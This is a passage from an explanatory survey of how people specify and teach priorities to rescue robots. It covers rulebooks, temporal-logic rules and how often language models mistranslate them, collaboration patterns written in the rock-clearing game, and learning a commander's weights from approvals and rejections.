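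The right ranking may also depend on the situation. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let each context have its own ranking. Their method computes a policy for each ranking and combines them into a single policy without cycles. If cycles were allowed, a robot that ranks safety first in a smoky corridor might retreat to the lobby, where it ranks speed first and so goes back into the corridor.

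### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed limit, for example, can count the time a car spends above 45 km/h. A rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can. Because no outcome is ruled out completely, the robot can always look for the least bad one.

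The rulebook also ranks the rules, but it can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, A violates some higher-ranked rule less than B does.

Applied to the two search plans, the violations might be:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risk at 2 or below (units above 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Check every likely victim (number left out of 2) | 0 | 1 |
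| Finish quickly (minutes) | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the firefighter has ranked both risk and victims above time, but has not ranked them against each other. A does worse on risk, B does worse on victims, and no higher rule makes up for either, so the rulebook leaves the choice open. If the firefighter adds that risk outranks victims, the robot chooses B. With the reverse ranking, it chooses A.

With risk ranked above victims, the robot chooses B in all four situations from the earlier table. B and D tie on risk because both are below 2, so the robot compares the number of victims. After the tremor, both plans violate the risk rule, but B violates it less. Tiny differences in risk still cause trouble above the threshold, where a plan that checks nobody at a risk of 2.4 would beat B at 2.5.

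Rulebooks can have the same faults as strict rankings and weighted sums, because they include both as special cases. Censi and colleagues note that a rulebook with every rule in a single strict order is a lexicographic ranking. They also allow engineers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes ordinary weighting as the case where all the rules have equal rank. A teacher could use both, for instance by ranking human safety above all else and using weights to trade time against battery charge.

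Censi and colleagues proved that a person can refine a rulebook in three ways without undoing any strict preference between outcomes that it already contains: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others. The proof does not cover adding a rule near the top, where a new safety warning usually belongs, and adding one there could reverse choices that the person had already approved.

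In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, because hitting the vehicle there left more room to brake. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Changing the order of two rules led to a faster impact, but one that was not the car's fault.

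The company's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They reported examples of planned paths but no error rates. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to plans with uncertain outcomes, which a search robot would need because it rarely knows exactly how a route will turn out.

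People can also write exceptions into the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. An exception specifies when the robot may break the rule, but someone has to think of it beforehand. A ranking can also settle conflicts that nobody foresaw, although it may do so badly.

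### Rules about order and time

A plan's total risk and duration don't show the order of the robot's actions. If the firefighter says "Stay out of the laboratory until the gas is off", the robot needs a way to represent "until". Temporal logic does this by combining simple statements, such as "the robot is in the laboratory", with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

| Instruction | Formula, written in words |
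|---|---|
| "Never enter the boiler room" | always (not in the boiler room) |
| "Check the stairwell, then the offices" | eventually (at the stairwell, and eventually at the offices) |
| "Stay out of the laboratory until the gas is off" | (not in the laboratory) until (gas off) |
| "If you detect gas, go to the exit and report" | always (if gas, then eventually at the exit and reporting) |

The formulas are more literal than ordinary speech. The second formula allows the robot to visit the offices first, as long as it goes back to them after the stairwell. In the third, the standard "until" requires someone to turn off the gas at some point. If nobody does, the robot breaks the rule even if it never enters the laboratory. A weaker form of "until" removes this requirement.

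Some rules must also specify timing. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen every hour and the other rooms every other hour. Signal temporal logic, which *STeP* (2026) uses to interpret instructions for robots, attaches a time window to each operator. The firefighter can then require the robot to report gas within 60 seconds of detecting it, instead of at some later time.

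Given such a formula and a model of the robot, a planner can construct behaviour that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that this guarantee depends on how well the formula was translated, its terms were matched to real places, and the robot's actions were modelled. If the robot has matched "the laboratory" to the wrong room, it can provably stay out of that room and still enter the gas. A planner that must satisfy the whole formula can also be left with no permitted plan, as with any hard limit. Rulebooks can avoid this problem because their rules can measure how far a plan departs from a temporal formula.

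### How often translation goes wrong

Few firefighters can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate ordinary instructions. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two large models that run in remote data centres and a small translator of their own that runs on the robot. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. These are the error rates:

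| Translator | 678 commands to visit places, move objects and take photos | 1,992 sentences with complex nested rules | 599 commands to a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5% | 26.7% | 3.8% |
| Small onboard translator | 20.0% | 33.7% | 4.6% |

The mine rover is the closest of these to a rescue robot. Its rules include going to the exit and reporting when it detects gas, and holding still when a person is near. But a language model paraphrased the test commands, so the low error rates may not carry over to what people say underground.

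Errors also add up over a working day. If each translation has a 2.8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that ten rules are all correct is about 75%. If the chance of error is 9%, it is about 39%.

For the rover, the small translator answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. A program then assembles the answers into a formula. This takes about 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and needs no network connection, which a damaged building may not have. The formula is always valid, but it can still be the wrong one, and the translator cannot express a rule that its questions don't cover.

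A translator can also ask the person when it is unsure. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator that builds a formula one symbol at a time and asks a language model ten times for each symbol. It uses 200 solved examples to decide which answers it can safely discard. If more than one remains, it consults a second model, and if the two models still leave several options, it asks the person to choose. With a target of 99%, it got 99.24% of formulas right and needed a person's help with 4% of them. Without the second model, it needed help with 36.5%. Other translators, working without help, got between 53.5% and 87.4% right on similar tasks.

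On unfamiliar kinds of task, such as relaying messages and answering questions, the translator was right only 84.5% of the time with the same 99% target. Its error rate was about twenty times as high as on familiar tasks, but the share of formulas it referred to a person rose only from 4% to 6%. The 99% guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the solved examples and that the person always picks the right option when asked. A firefighter's rules might well be of an unfamiliar kind, and the robot would give little sign that its translations had become less reliable.

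Many of the errors that Sundarsingh and colleagues found came from misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model wrote a formula that required the robot to be at the monument at all times, including before it set off. Other instructions were ambiguous. In one, the robot had to keep out of a region until it reached a certain street "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. It is unclear whether the delivery can start before the robot reaches the street. The researchers chose one reading as correct, so a translator could be marked wrong for a reasonable interpretation.

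Written safety rules can be harder to translate because they leave many details unstated. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translated laboratory rules into automatic checks that can block or change a robot's action. To enforce "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite", the robot needs to know which other chemical the rule refers to, which actions count as mixing and what is already in the container. On rules from a type of source absent from its training data, the system matched the correct condition exactly only 23.1% of the time. Even so, unsafe events in simulated laboratories fell to 23.8%, compared with 39.5% when the same language model wrote the checks without the extra training. The system intervened wrongly 6.2% of the time. Imperfect checks can therefore prevent some accidents, but a robot that relied on these would still have many.

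Vague wording can make a limit too broad. In the simulated gym that Santos and colleagues used, "Avoid the floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the correct size, while "Avoid the exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the correct size, which covered most of the room. In a narrow building, an error like that could leave the robot with no permitted route.

These tests used written text, and spoken instructions add further errors. *Speech-to-Trajectory* (2025) corrupted 925 movement commands in several ways to imitate poor audio. Its model handled missing words well but was much less accurate when a command was cut short or another voice interrupted, both of which are likely at a fire.

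A correct rule can also come too late for the robot to follow it fully. In the simulated gym, the robot needed three seconds to work out which positions a new limit had made unsafe. When the instruction came 12 seconds into the run, the robot was already too close to avoid the unsafe area completely, and the filter could only get it out as quickly as possible.

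## Rules and collaboration patterns that people can write and edit

A rule narrows the robot's choice among actions it already has. Sometimes the firefighter needs it to do something new. For example, the robot may reach a closed door with a medical kit behind it but have no action for opening doors. It then has to learn one during the job.

### Teaching a planner a new action

Many robots choose what to do with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Each action has conditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. The robot at the door might have just two actions:

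| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a neighbouring place | The way there is open | The robot is there |
| Pick up an object | The robot is beside the object | The robot holds the object |

The robot must be beside the kit to hold it, and it needs an open way into the room to get there. Neither action opens the door, so the planner finds no plan.

Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues (2012), in *Tell me when and why to do it!*, demonstrated a robot that fills such gaps from speech. Suppose the firefighter says, "When you are at a closed door, you can push it open." The robot first parses the sentence, which means working out its grammatical structure. The clause beginning with "when" gives the conditions. "Push" names what to do, and has to correspond to movements the robot can already make. "Open" gives the effect. The robot then adds a row to its table:

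| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Push a door | The robot is at the door, and the door is closed | The door is open |

Finally, it runs the planner again. The new plan is to drive to the door, push it, drive into the room and pick up the kit. The planner found these four steps without the firefighter listing them, because driving requires an open way and the new action provides one.

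This lesson gives the robot more plans to score without changing its priorities. If the robot already knew of another kit nine minutes away and the new plan takes two minutes, it will now fetch the nearer kit, even though it gives time the same weight as before.

The explanation needs to give both the effect of the new action and its full conditions. Without the effect, the planner would never use the action, because pushing doors would not bring any goal closer. A closed door may also be holding back a fire, and a robot that learned only the sentence above would push it anyway. The firefighter could add "if the door is cool", but then the robot needs a way to measure the temperature. If it has none, a planner that acts only when its conditions have been confirmed will leave every door shut.

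Cantrell and colleagues' robot could also update its record of the present situation from what people told it. A statement such as "The kit is in the storeroom" changes one fact in that record, while the lesson about doors changes every later plan that involves a closed door. The researchers worked through one example in detail and examined how well the robot responded to commands from untrained people.

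People often get an instruction wrong at first and then correct themselves. *Do this instead*, by Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, describes a system that handles these corrections both while a person is teaching and while the robot is acting. If the firefighter says "push the door, no, pull it" during the lesson, the robot only has to store the right action. If the robot is already pushing, it also has to stop and plan from wherever the half-finished action has left it.

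### Calling a play and changing it

Someone directing ten robots has no time to explain each action. They can instead prepare joint plans in advance and call them by name. In American football, a play is a rehearsed plan that gives each player a role, and an audible is a change that a player calls out at the last moment. *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson* (Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues, 2020) applied both ideas to a simulated wildfire.

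A human operator must evacuate a small town during a fire with ten drones and one rescue vehicle. To start a search play, the operator names the drones and the area. The drones divide the area among themselves, and if one leaves to guide a resident, the others adjust their routes to cover its share. In other plays, drones watch the fire, broadcast a warning, follow a resident or lead one to safety. The operator gives all these orders by voice to a virtual character, which passes them on and reports back. This approach was partly motivated by earlier research, cited by Chaffey and colleagues, in which performance fell when one person had to coordinate more than 8 to 12 robots.

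The plays leave out much of what the operator learns during the rescue. For example, one man refuses to leave his work until the operator persuades him. A van driver is stranded with elderly patients and needs the vehicle, which can carry only one household per trip. The operator might take a drone out of the search to talk to the man, or send the vehicle to the van first.

Thirty-one people took the operator's role. The researchers had not yet trained software to understand them, so two hidden people listened and controlled the drones and the character's replies. This setup let the researchers collect examples of how people phrase plays and changes, but they could not measure how often a machine would misunderstand them.

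A change to a play also doesn't specify how long it should last. If it applies only to the play under way, the operator has to repeat it next time. A temporary change makes sense when a fallen tree has blocked a street today. But if the operator has discovered that a recorded warning rarely persuades anyone, the play itself should change.

### Editing what the robot displays

Changing a stored lesson is easier when the person can see it. In *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching Using Augmented Reality*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a headset that overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. Their robot had learned from human demonstrations how to open bottles. It stored the task as a diagram whose branches are either steps to do in order or alternatives to choose between.

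The headset displays this diagram next to the robot and marks the path the robot is following. It also shows things that an onlooker cannot see, such as how much force the gripper is applying. These displays explain the robot's behavior to the wearer, which helps the wearer teach it. If the robot fails to open a new kind of bottle, the wearer can find the step where it went wrong, teach the missing action and attach it to the diagram at that point. For a cap that turns only when pressed down, the wearer would add a pressing step before the turn.

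A person who sees only the failure might demonstrate the whole task again, and the robot would still have to work out which part of the new demonstration mattered. The diagram lets the person point to that part. Like any display of stored steps, though, it contains no weights, so a person can see from it that the robot turns the cap before pressing it, but not that the robot gives speed too much weight.

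### Clearing rocks with a robot that only learns from rewards

Someone could have planned the lessons in the door, play and bottle examples in advance, but teams also develop habits without planning them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO have studied whether people can notice these habits and write them down for the robot. Their experiments use a game built with MATRX, a software package for simulating teams of people and machines.

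In the game, an earthquake has buried a victim under a pile of rocks. A human player and a virtual robot must remove the rocks in front of the victim and clear a path from the left or the right. They should work quickly and let as few rocks as possible fall on the victim. The robot can lift large and small rocks and break large ones, while the human can lift only small ones. However, the human can foresee which rocks will fall when the robot removes one.

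Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, used the game to study how the two partners adapt when they cannot talk. The robot had three ready-made strategies: "picking up all", "passive large rocks" and "breaking". It divided each round into four phases by how many rocks were left, and learned which strategy to use in each. It therefore had only twelve numbers to learn, one for each strategy in each phase.

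The robot lost points for time and for harm to the victim, so every score was negative. Because its estimates started at zero, an untried strategy always looked better than one it had tried. It used each strategy in turn in the first three rounds, and from the fourth round it chose according to what it had learned. Participants played five rounds of an easier level and then three of a harder one. The harder level had a brown rock that nobody could pick up, and the rescue became impossible if it fell on the victim.

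The 22 of 24 participants who provided usable data rated the collaboration highly after the first round, but their ratings dropped when the robot switched to its second strategy. Ratings rose again in the fourth round, when the robot began to choose for itself, then fell when the brown rock appeared and later partly recovered. According to van Zoelen and colleagues, people probably liked the first strategy because it was the easiest to work with. The robot's later experiments may have helped it, but its partners found them hard to understand.

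The researchers identified 23 recurring interaction patterns from recordings and interviews. Five were stable ways of working. For example, some players alternated between clearing small rocks and waiting for the robot to move large ones, and others spent their time preventing damage that the robot was about to cause. The other 18 were sudden changes, often after a surprise.

Several of these changes were attempts to teach. Some players moved close to the robot to get its attention, or carried out the actions they wanted it to copy. Others kept away from it in case it misread their movements. The robot could not benefit directly from any of this because it learned only from time and harm. Van Zoelen's *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, found that the robot learned similar strategies with most players. It stuck to a strategy more readily when the player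 had adapted to it, so the players did much of the adapting.

### Writing a collaboration pattern

The next step was to let players tell the robot what they had noticed. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns*, designed an editor for collaboration patterns. A collaboration pattern is a readable record of a situation and the human and robot actions that should follow it. Unlike a play, which someone defines before the task, a pattern comes from the team's experience, and the team can keep revising it.

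The editor has two empty areas, headed "Situation" and "What we do". The player drags coloured blocks for people, objects, places and actions into them. To describe the habit of taking turns, the player would show a pile of large and small rocks under "Situation". Under "What we do", the player would show the human clearing small rocks, the human waiting and the robot clearing large ones. The blocks come from a fixed vocabulary that the robot also uses, so it does not have to interpret free text, but the player can only teach it things that have blocks.

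Ten students finishing AI-related master's degrees tested the editor. They practised the game, watched 14 clips from the earlier experiment and described the patterns they saw. Their descriptions generally made sense and at least partly matched the researchers' own. About half the students described a clip using several small patterns, which they reused for other clips.

Their omissions are more informative. They often recorded that the robot waited but ignored every case in which the human had to wait for the robot. Most wrote some patterns that treated the human's and the robot's actions separately, without the coordination the editor was meant to capture. They also omitted places and objects that seemed obvious from the situation. A human teammate would fill in these gaps without noticing, but a robot that follows the pattern literally might clear its large rocks before the person has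 moved the small ones.

The students also struggled to describe a human directing the robot. Some wrote that the human stood still or moved back and forth, and others put the human's actions under "Situation". Several wanted to state what triggered an action or what it would cause, but the editor had no proper place for either. Van Zoelen and colleagues recommended adding conditions and effects to individual actions. A planner needs this information, and in this game it is also what the human knows best. For example, the explanation "If you remove the large rock, the small one above it will fall" would let the robot work out when the order "Remove the large rock" is a bad idea.

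These students were describing other people's teamwork from video. For her thesis, van Zoelen put the editor into the game as a "Collaboration Book", so that players could write patterns for their own robot between actions. The robot could carry out a pattern when the situation matched. Teams with the editor improved more over time than teams without it, and their players rated the collaboration much more positively. The extra improvement did not last when the task became more complex. Players also began to use the patterns to direct the robot, so the two stopped adapting to each other the way they did in teams without the editor.

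Letting one partner take over through the editor is a drawback in a study of mutual adaptation, but a firefighter who wants to keep the robot off a weak floor may want that control. The risk is that people will also overrule the robot when it has better information.

Two experiments with a different search-and-rescue game suggest that teaching and understanding can improve without improving the team's results. Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, tested planned exchanges that prompt a person and a robot to learn from each other, with a hidden human playing the robot's part. People came to understand the robot better, but the team worked no more smoothly and rescued no more effectively, and many people still treated the robot as a tool. Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI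 Teams*, used an autonomous robot. People appreciated the robot more, interacted with it more and again understood it better, but the team's performance did not improve. Both experiments concerned what the human learned, so they don't show what a robot could gain from a well-written pattern.

### Giving one team's pattern to another

A pattern that stays in the robot's memory might also help people who have never worked with the robot. Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026), in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, collected 209 patterns that players had written in earlier rock-clearing studies. They loaded one into the robot's memory and had 20 new students each play eight rounds of the same game, in which the students could write their own patterns and read the robot's updates in a chat window.

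To choose a pattern, the researchers turned each one into a small graph, with points for the situation and for each human and robot action in order. Another point recorded how the round went, including the time, the rocks left, the harm to the victim and whether the team succeeded. They trained a neural network to tell the types of point apart, such as a robot's first action from its second, then used the network's internal numbers to sort the patterns into five groups.

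In one group of 38 patterns, 42% of the rounds had ended in a rescue. The other groups ranged from 17% to 36%. The patterns in this group were also simple, mostly two robot actions in a row with nothing for the human to do. The researchers picked the group for these two reasons and took the pattern nearest its centre:

| Situation | What the human does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| There is a large rock on top of the pile | Nothing specified | Picks up the large rock, then drops it on the right-hand side |

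People chose this pattern's group after looking at the statistics, although the paper's abstract describes the pattern as automatically selected. The network did not predict which pattern would help a new team. The success rates also cover whole rounds, so they reflect everything a team did, not only the pattern. A group could have looked effective just because many of its patterns came from easy rounds.

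The choice does have a sensible explanation, because only the robot can lift large rocks. A newcomer who doesn't yet know this gets a robot that starts on them anyway. The results, by round, were:

| Round | Rescued, no pattern loaded | Rescued, pattern loaded | Mean harm, no pattern loaded | Mean harm, pattern loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 55% | 733 | 160 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 65% | 324 | 255 |
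| 3 | 52.4% | 75% | 257 | 465 |
| 4 | 47.6% | 75% | 286 | 160 |
| 5 | 23.8% | 30% | 457 | 470 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 15% | 476 | 520 |
| 7 | 23.8% | 5% | 310 | 880 |
| 8 | 25% | 10% | 535 | 1,190 |
| Average | 25.7% | 41.3% | 422 | 513 |

Over the 160 rounds with the pattern, the rescue rate was 41.3%, compared with 25.7% without it, but this advantage reversed halfway through. In the first four rounds, the rate was 67.5% with the pattern and about 32% without it, and mean harm was lower with it, at 260 compared with 400. In the last four, the rate was 15% with the pattern and about 19% without it, and mean harm was higher with it, at 765 compared with about 445.

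The brown rock probably accounts for much of the change. Kim and colleagues describe the last three rounds as the harder ones, but they also state that the brown rock appears from round 5, which would fit the drop in both groups. The loaded pattern doesn't refer to the brown rock. Under it, the robot removes any large rock from the top of the pile, regardless of what that rock is holding in place. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra harm to rocks that fell when the robot removed large ones, the danger the human in this game is supposed to foresee.

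Mean time per round fell by 283 seconds, from 2,588 to 2,305, but rescues may not have become that much faster. In round 7, teams with the pattern had their shortest mean time, 1,994 seconds, but saved only one victim in 20 attempts. In the 2021 version of the game, a round ended as soon as a rescue became impossible. If that rule still applied, quick failures lowered the mean time.

The comparison group came from an earlier study, so assignment to the two groups was not random. Differences in who took part, or when, could have affected the results. The 160 rounds also came from only 20 people, and a player who did well in one round was likely to do well in the next. Kim and colleagues therefore report the difference without a formal statistical comparison. The round 1 result is still hard to dismiss as luck, since 11 of the 20 new players rescued the victim and nobody in the comparison group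 did. The lower success in rounds 7 and 8 reflects a difference of only a few rescues, although the rise in harm in those rounds was large.

The study also did not try any other pattern. A randomly chosen one, or one recommended by an experienced player, might have worked just as well. The benefit could have come from any instruction that got the robot moving large rocks early.

All 20 players received the same pattern, which came from a team they had never met and required no input from them. The experiment shows that a robot can reuse a lesson, but not that it can learn what a new partner cares about. A player who would rather work slowly than risk another rockfall started with the same robot as a player in a hurry. The researchers set the priority behind the pattern when they compared the groups and put rescues first. If they had put the victim's safety first, they would have looked at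 the group with the lowest mean harm, 246, where only 17% of rounds ended in a rescue.

But a person could have changed the pattern, because it is readable. Kim and colleagues suggest that rescue teams could collect such patterns from training exercises and debriefings, and that operators could revise or disable them before use. Here, it might have been enough to add a condition under "Situation" limiting the pattern to cases with no brown rock. If the teams had then done as well as the comparison group in rounds 5 to 8, their average rescue rate would have been about 43% and their mean harm about 352, both better than either group's actual results. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and a player would have had to recognise the danger before the first harder round or soon after it.

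## Learning priorities from approvals and rejections

A firefighter may have no time to write or edit a pattern but can still approve or reject a move that a robot proposes. Like a single demonstration, one answer fits many sets of weights, but over several proposals the answers start to fit some sets better than others.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of teaching with a computer game in which a human commander guides three robot scouts.

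### The scout exploration game

The scouts must cross a 20-by-20-tile map from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite corner. Each tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close. The scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal counts, as percentages that add up to 100, but the commander cannot move the scouts directly.

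When the three scouts need guidance, each proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects. A scout follows an accepted route unless something blocks it. After a rejection, the scout must update its estimate of the weights and choose a new route without asking again, so the commander cannot steer it by rejecting routes until it proposes the right one.

The scouts share one estimate of the commander's priorities, which starts at 25% for each goal, and they always propose the plan that scores best under it. They could have learned more per question by asking about plans they were unsure of, but Yuan and colleagues expected such questions to make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing the best-scoring plan also shows the commander what the scouts have learned so far. If all three proposed routes ignore the bombs and the commander cares about them, the commander can see that the estimate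 is wrong.

### Taking an answer literally

The scouts first take each answer at face value. If the commander accepts a proposal, plans that include it probably fit the true weights better than plans that leave it out. The noisily rational model turns this into a probability:

P(accept) = exp(β × R(with)) / [exp(β × R(with)) + exp(β × R(without))]

R(with) is the score of the team's candidate plans that include the proposal, and R(without) is the score of those that don't. The model treats the three answers as independent, so the probability of a set of answers is the product of their individual probabilities.

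The scouts then shift the weights in the direction that makes the commander's actual answers more probable. For each proposal and each goal:

change in weight = learning rate × β × (feature value in the option the commander chose − feature value the robot expected)

The learning rate limits how far one answer can move the weights. The expected feature value averages over accepting and rejecting, using the probability the robot had assigned to each. If necessary, the program then adjusts the weights so that they stay positive and add up to one.

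Suppose one scout proposes a detour to inspect a suspicious device. These invented feature values show how well the team would do on each goal:

| Goal | With the detour | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Bombs | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Exploration | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resources | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If all four weights are 0.25, both options score 0.5, so the robot puts the chance of acceptance at 50%. The expected value for bombs is 0.45, halfway between 0.7 for acceptance and 0.2 for rejection. If the commander accepts, the actual value is 0.7, which is 0.25 higher than expected. With β at 2 and a learning rate of 0.2, the weight on bombs rises by 0.2 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.1, to 0.35. The weight on time falls by 0.1, to 0.15, because the commander gave up time for the detour. The other two weights stay the same.

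The robot now estimates a 55% chance that the commander will accept a similar detour. A second approval would be slightly less unexpected than the first and would change the weight on bombs by 0.09.

### Asking why the commander chose that answer

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose an answer for the effect it will have on the robot. The scouts allow for this with a pragmatic step, which resembles the way a pragmatic listener interprets instructions and descriptions. It assumes that the commander prefers feedback that brings the robots' weights closer to the true ones:

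P(feedback) ∝ exp(−β₂ × distance²)

The distance is between the true weights and the weights a literal robot would have after that feedback. β₂ is a second reliability number that measures how strongly the commander favours the most helpful feedback. The scouts don't know the true weights, so they substitute the result of their own literal update.

In the example, acceptance takes a literal robot to 0.15 for time and 0.35 for bombs. These are also the stand-ins for the true weights, so the distance is zero. Rejection would have led to 0.35 for time and 0.15 for bombs, a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With β₂ at 1, the model gives a probability of 52% that a helpful commander would accept. The scouts then take a further step:

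pragmatic step = 2 × β₂ × learning rate × (literal step for the actual feedback − average literal step)

For bombs, the average over all the feedback the commander could have given is 0.52 × 0.1 − 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.004. The pragmatic step is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.004), or about 0.04.

| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
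| After the literal step | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the pragmatic step | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a single proposal, the pragmatic step pushes the weights further in the same direction as the literal step, much as a higher learning rate would. If the literal step went the wrong way, the pragmatic step makes the error larger. With three proposals, the commander has eight combinations of answers to choose from, and comparing them can also change how much each answer counts.

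### What the robots' explanations added

Yuan and colleagues assigned each player one of seven sets of weights. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources. The players were students at two Californian universities. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups, which differed only in what the robots explained to them.

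One group saw the proposed routes with no reasons. A second also saw a brief reason, such as that a route was among the best for saving time. The third saw a fuller explanation that included drawbacks, such as "at the cost of map exploration and resource collection", and showed how the robots' estimated weights were changing. The program chose the form of these explanations based partly on the player's ratings of earlier ones.

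The researchers measured how well the robots had learned by comparing the robots' ranking of the four goals with the true one. They used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of goals in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random guessing. Four goals make six pairs, so random guessing would get three right on average. The third column below converts the reported values to the number of pairs in the right order, assuming no goals tie.

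| Group | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order, out of six | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 4.2 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 4.5 | 32.3 minutes |

The robots learned something in every group, and more when they explained their proposals. The difference in learning between brief and full explanations was small enough to be due to chance. Full explanations took players nearly ten minutes longer, which would be hard to justify in a real search if the explanations served only to teach the robots.

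The robots' rankings settled quickly, a quarter of the way through the game. Players gave feedback in about 16 rounds, so this took about four rounds, or a dozen answers. The rankings were still well short of perfect, though, and the remaining rounds improved them little. Kendall's tau also compares only the order of the goals, not the size of their weights. Two robots can rank the goals identically but choose different routes because one puts 30% of the weight on time and the other puts 70%.

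Yuan and colleagues also asked the players to estimate the robots' current weights. Players who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start. Those who received explanations improved, and players with full explanations were the most accurate from the halfway point onwards. Their estimates settled at about the halfway point, while those of players with brief explanations settled three-quarters of the way through.

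Explanations that help people teach may not help them judge how much the robot has learned. Brief explanations had led to better teaching a quarter of the way through the game, but the players who read them did not estimate the robots' weights more accurately than the proposals-only group until the end. Full explanations improved those estimates further without noticeably improving the teaching. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have been too busy to use the extra detail, or that choosing among eight combinations of answers may not require much understanding of the robots. The explanations made no measurable difference to trust.

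### How much the game proves

The researchers analysed 135 players, 45 in each group. They excluded another 13, who had passed every attention check, because their alignment scores were unusually high or low. Excluding people based on the outcome reduces the variation within each group and can make differences between groups look more certain than they are. The gap between robots that explained themselves and robots that didn't was large, so it may well remain with those 13 players included, but a reanalysis of all 148 would be more convincing.

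Because the researchers assigned the weights, they could compare the robots' estimates with a correct answer. Showing the percentages on the screen also made the commander's job unusually clear. A firefighter has no such display and may learn how much each goal matters only when two goals conflict. The players also had no stake in these priorities, so the experiment shows that robots can infer an assigned ranking, which may be easier than inferring what someone cares about.

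The robots started with a fixed list of four goals that could matter: time, bombs, exploration and resources. If a firefighter rejected a route because it would block the stretcher team, a robot with only these goals would have to attribute the refusal to one of them. The game also didn't let the commander say "Time matters most", a statement that might have taught the robots more than several rounds of answers.

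*Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an article from BIGAI, a Beijing institute involved in the research, describes the tests as simulations of a single task and leaves physical robots for future work. Yuan and colleagues also did not settle whether better alignment improves a team's results. Their scouts always reached the destination, so even a badly taught team could not fail outright.

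### When the teacher is not trying to teach

All three groups taught robots with the same learning method, so the game does not show whether the pragmatic step helped. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, provides better evidence. People taught simulated learners the values of coloured tiles on a five-by-five grid. In each round, they saw ten arrows showing which way to move from certain tiles, and picked the most helpful one. Every participant taught both a literal learner and one that also compared the chosen arrow with the others. The second learner came closer to the true values on all five maps.

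The researchers then replaced the people with a program that picked arrows at random. The pragmatic learner lost its advantage, probably because it treated random choices as deliberate. In other simulations, the learner did well even with a teacher that always picked the least helpful example, as long as its model of the teacher accounted for this. The pragmatic method therefore depends on a roughly correct model of the teacher. A tired firefighter who approves everything might fit the random model better than the helpful one.

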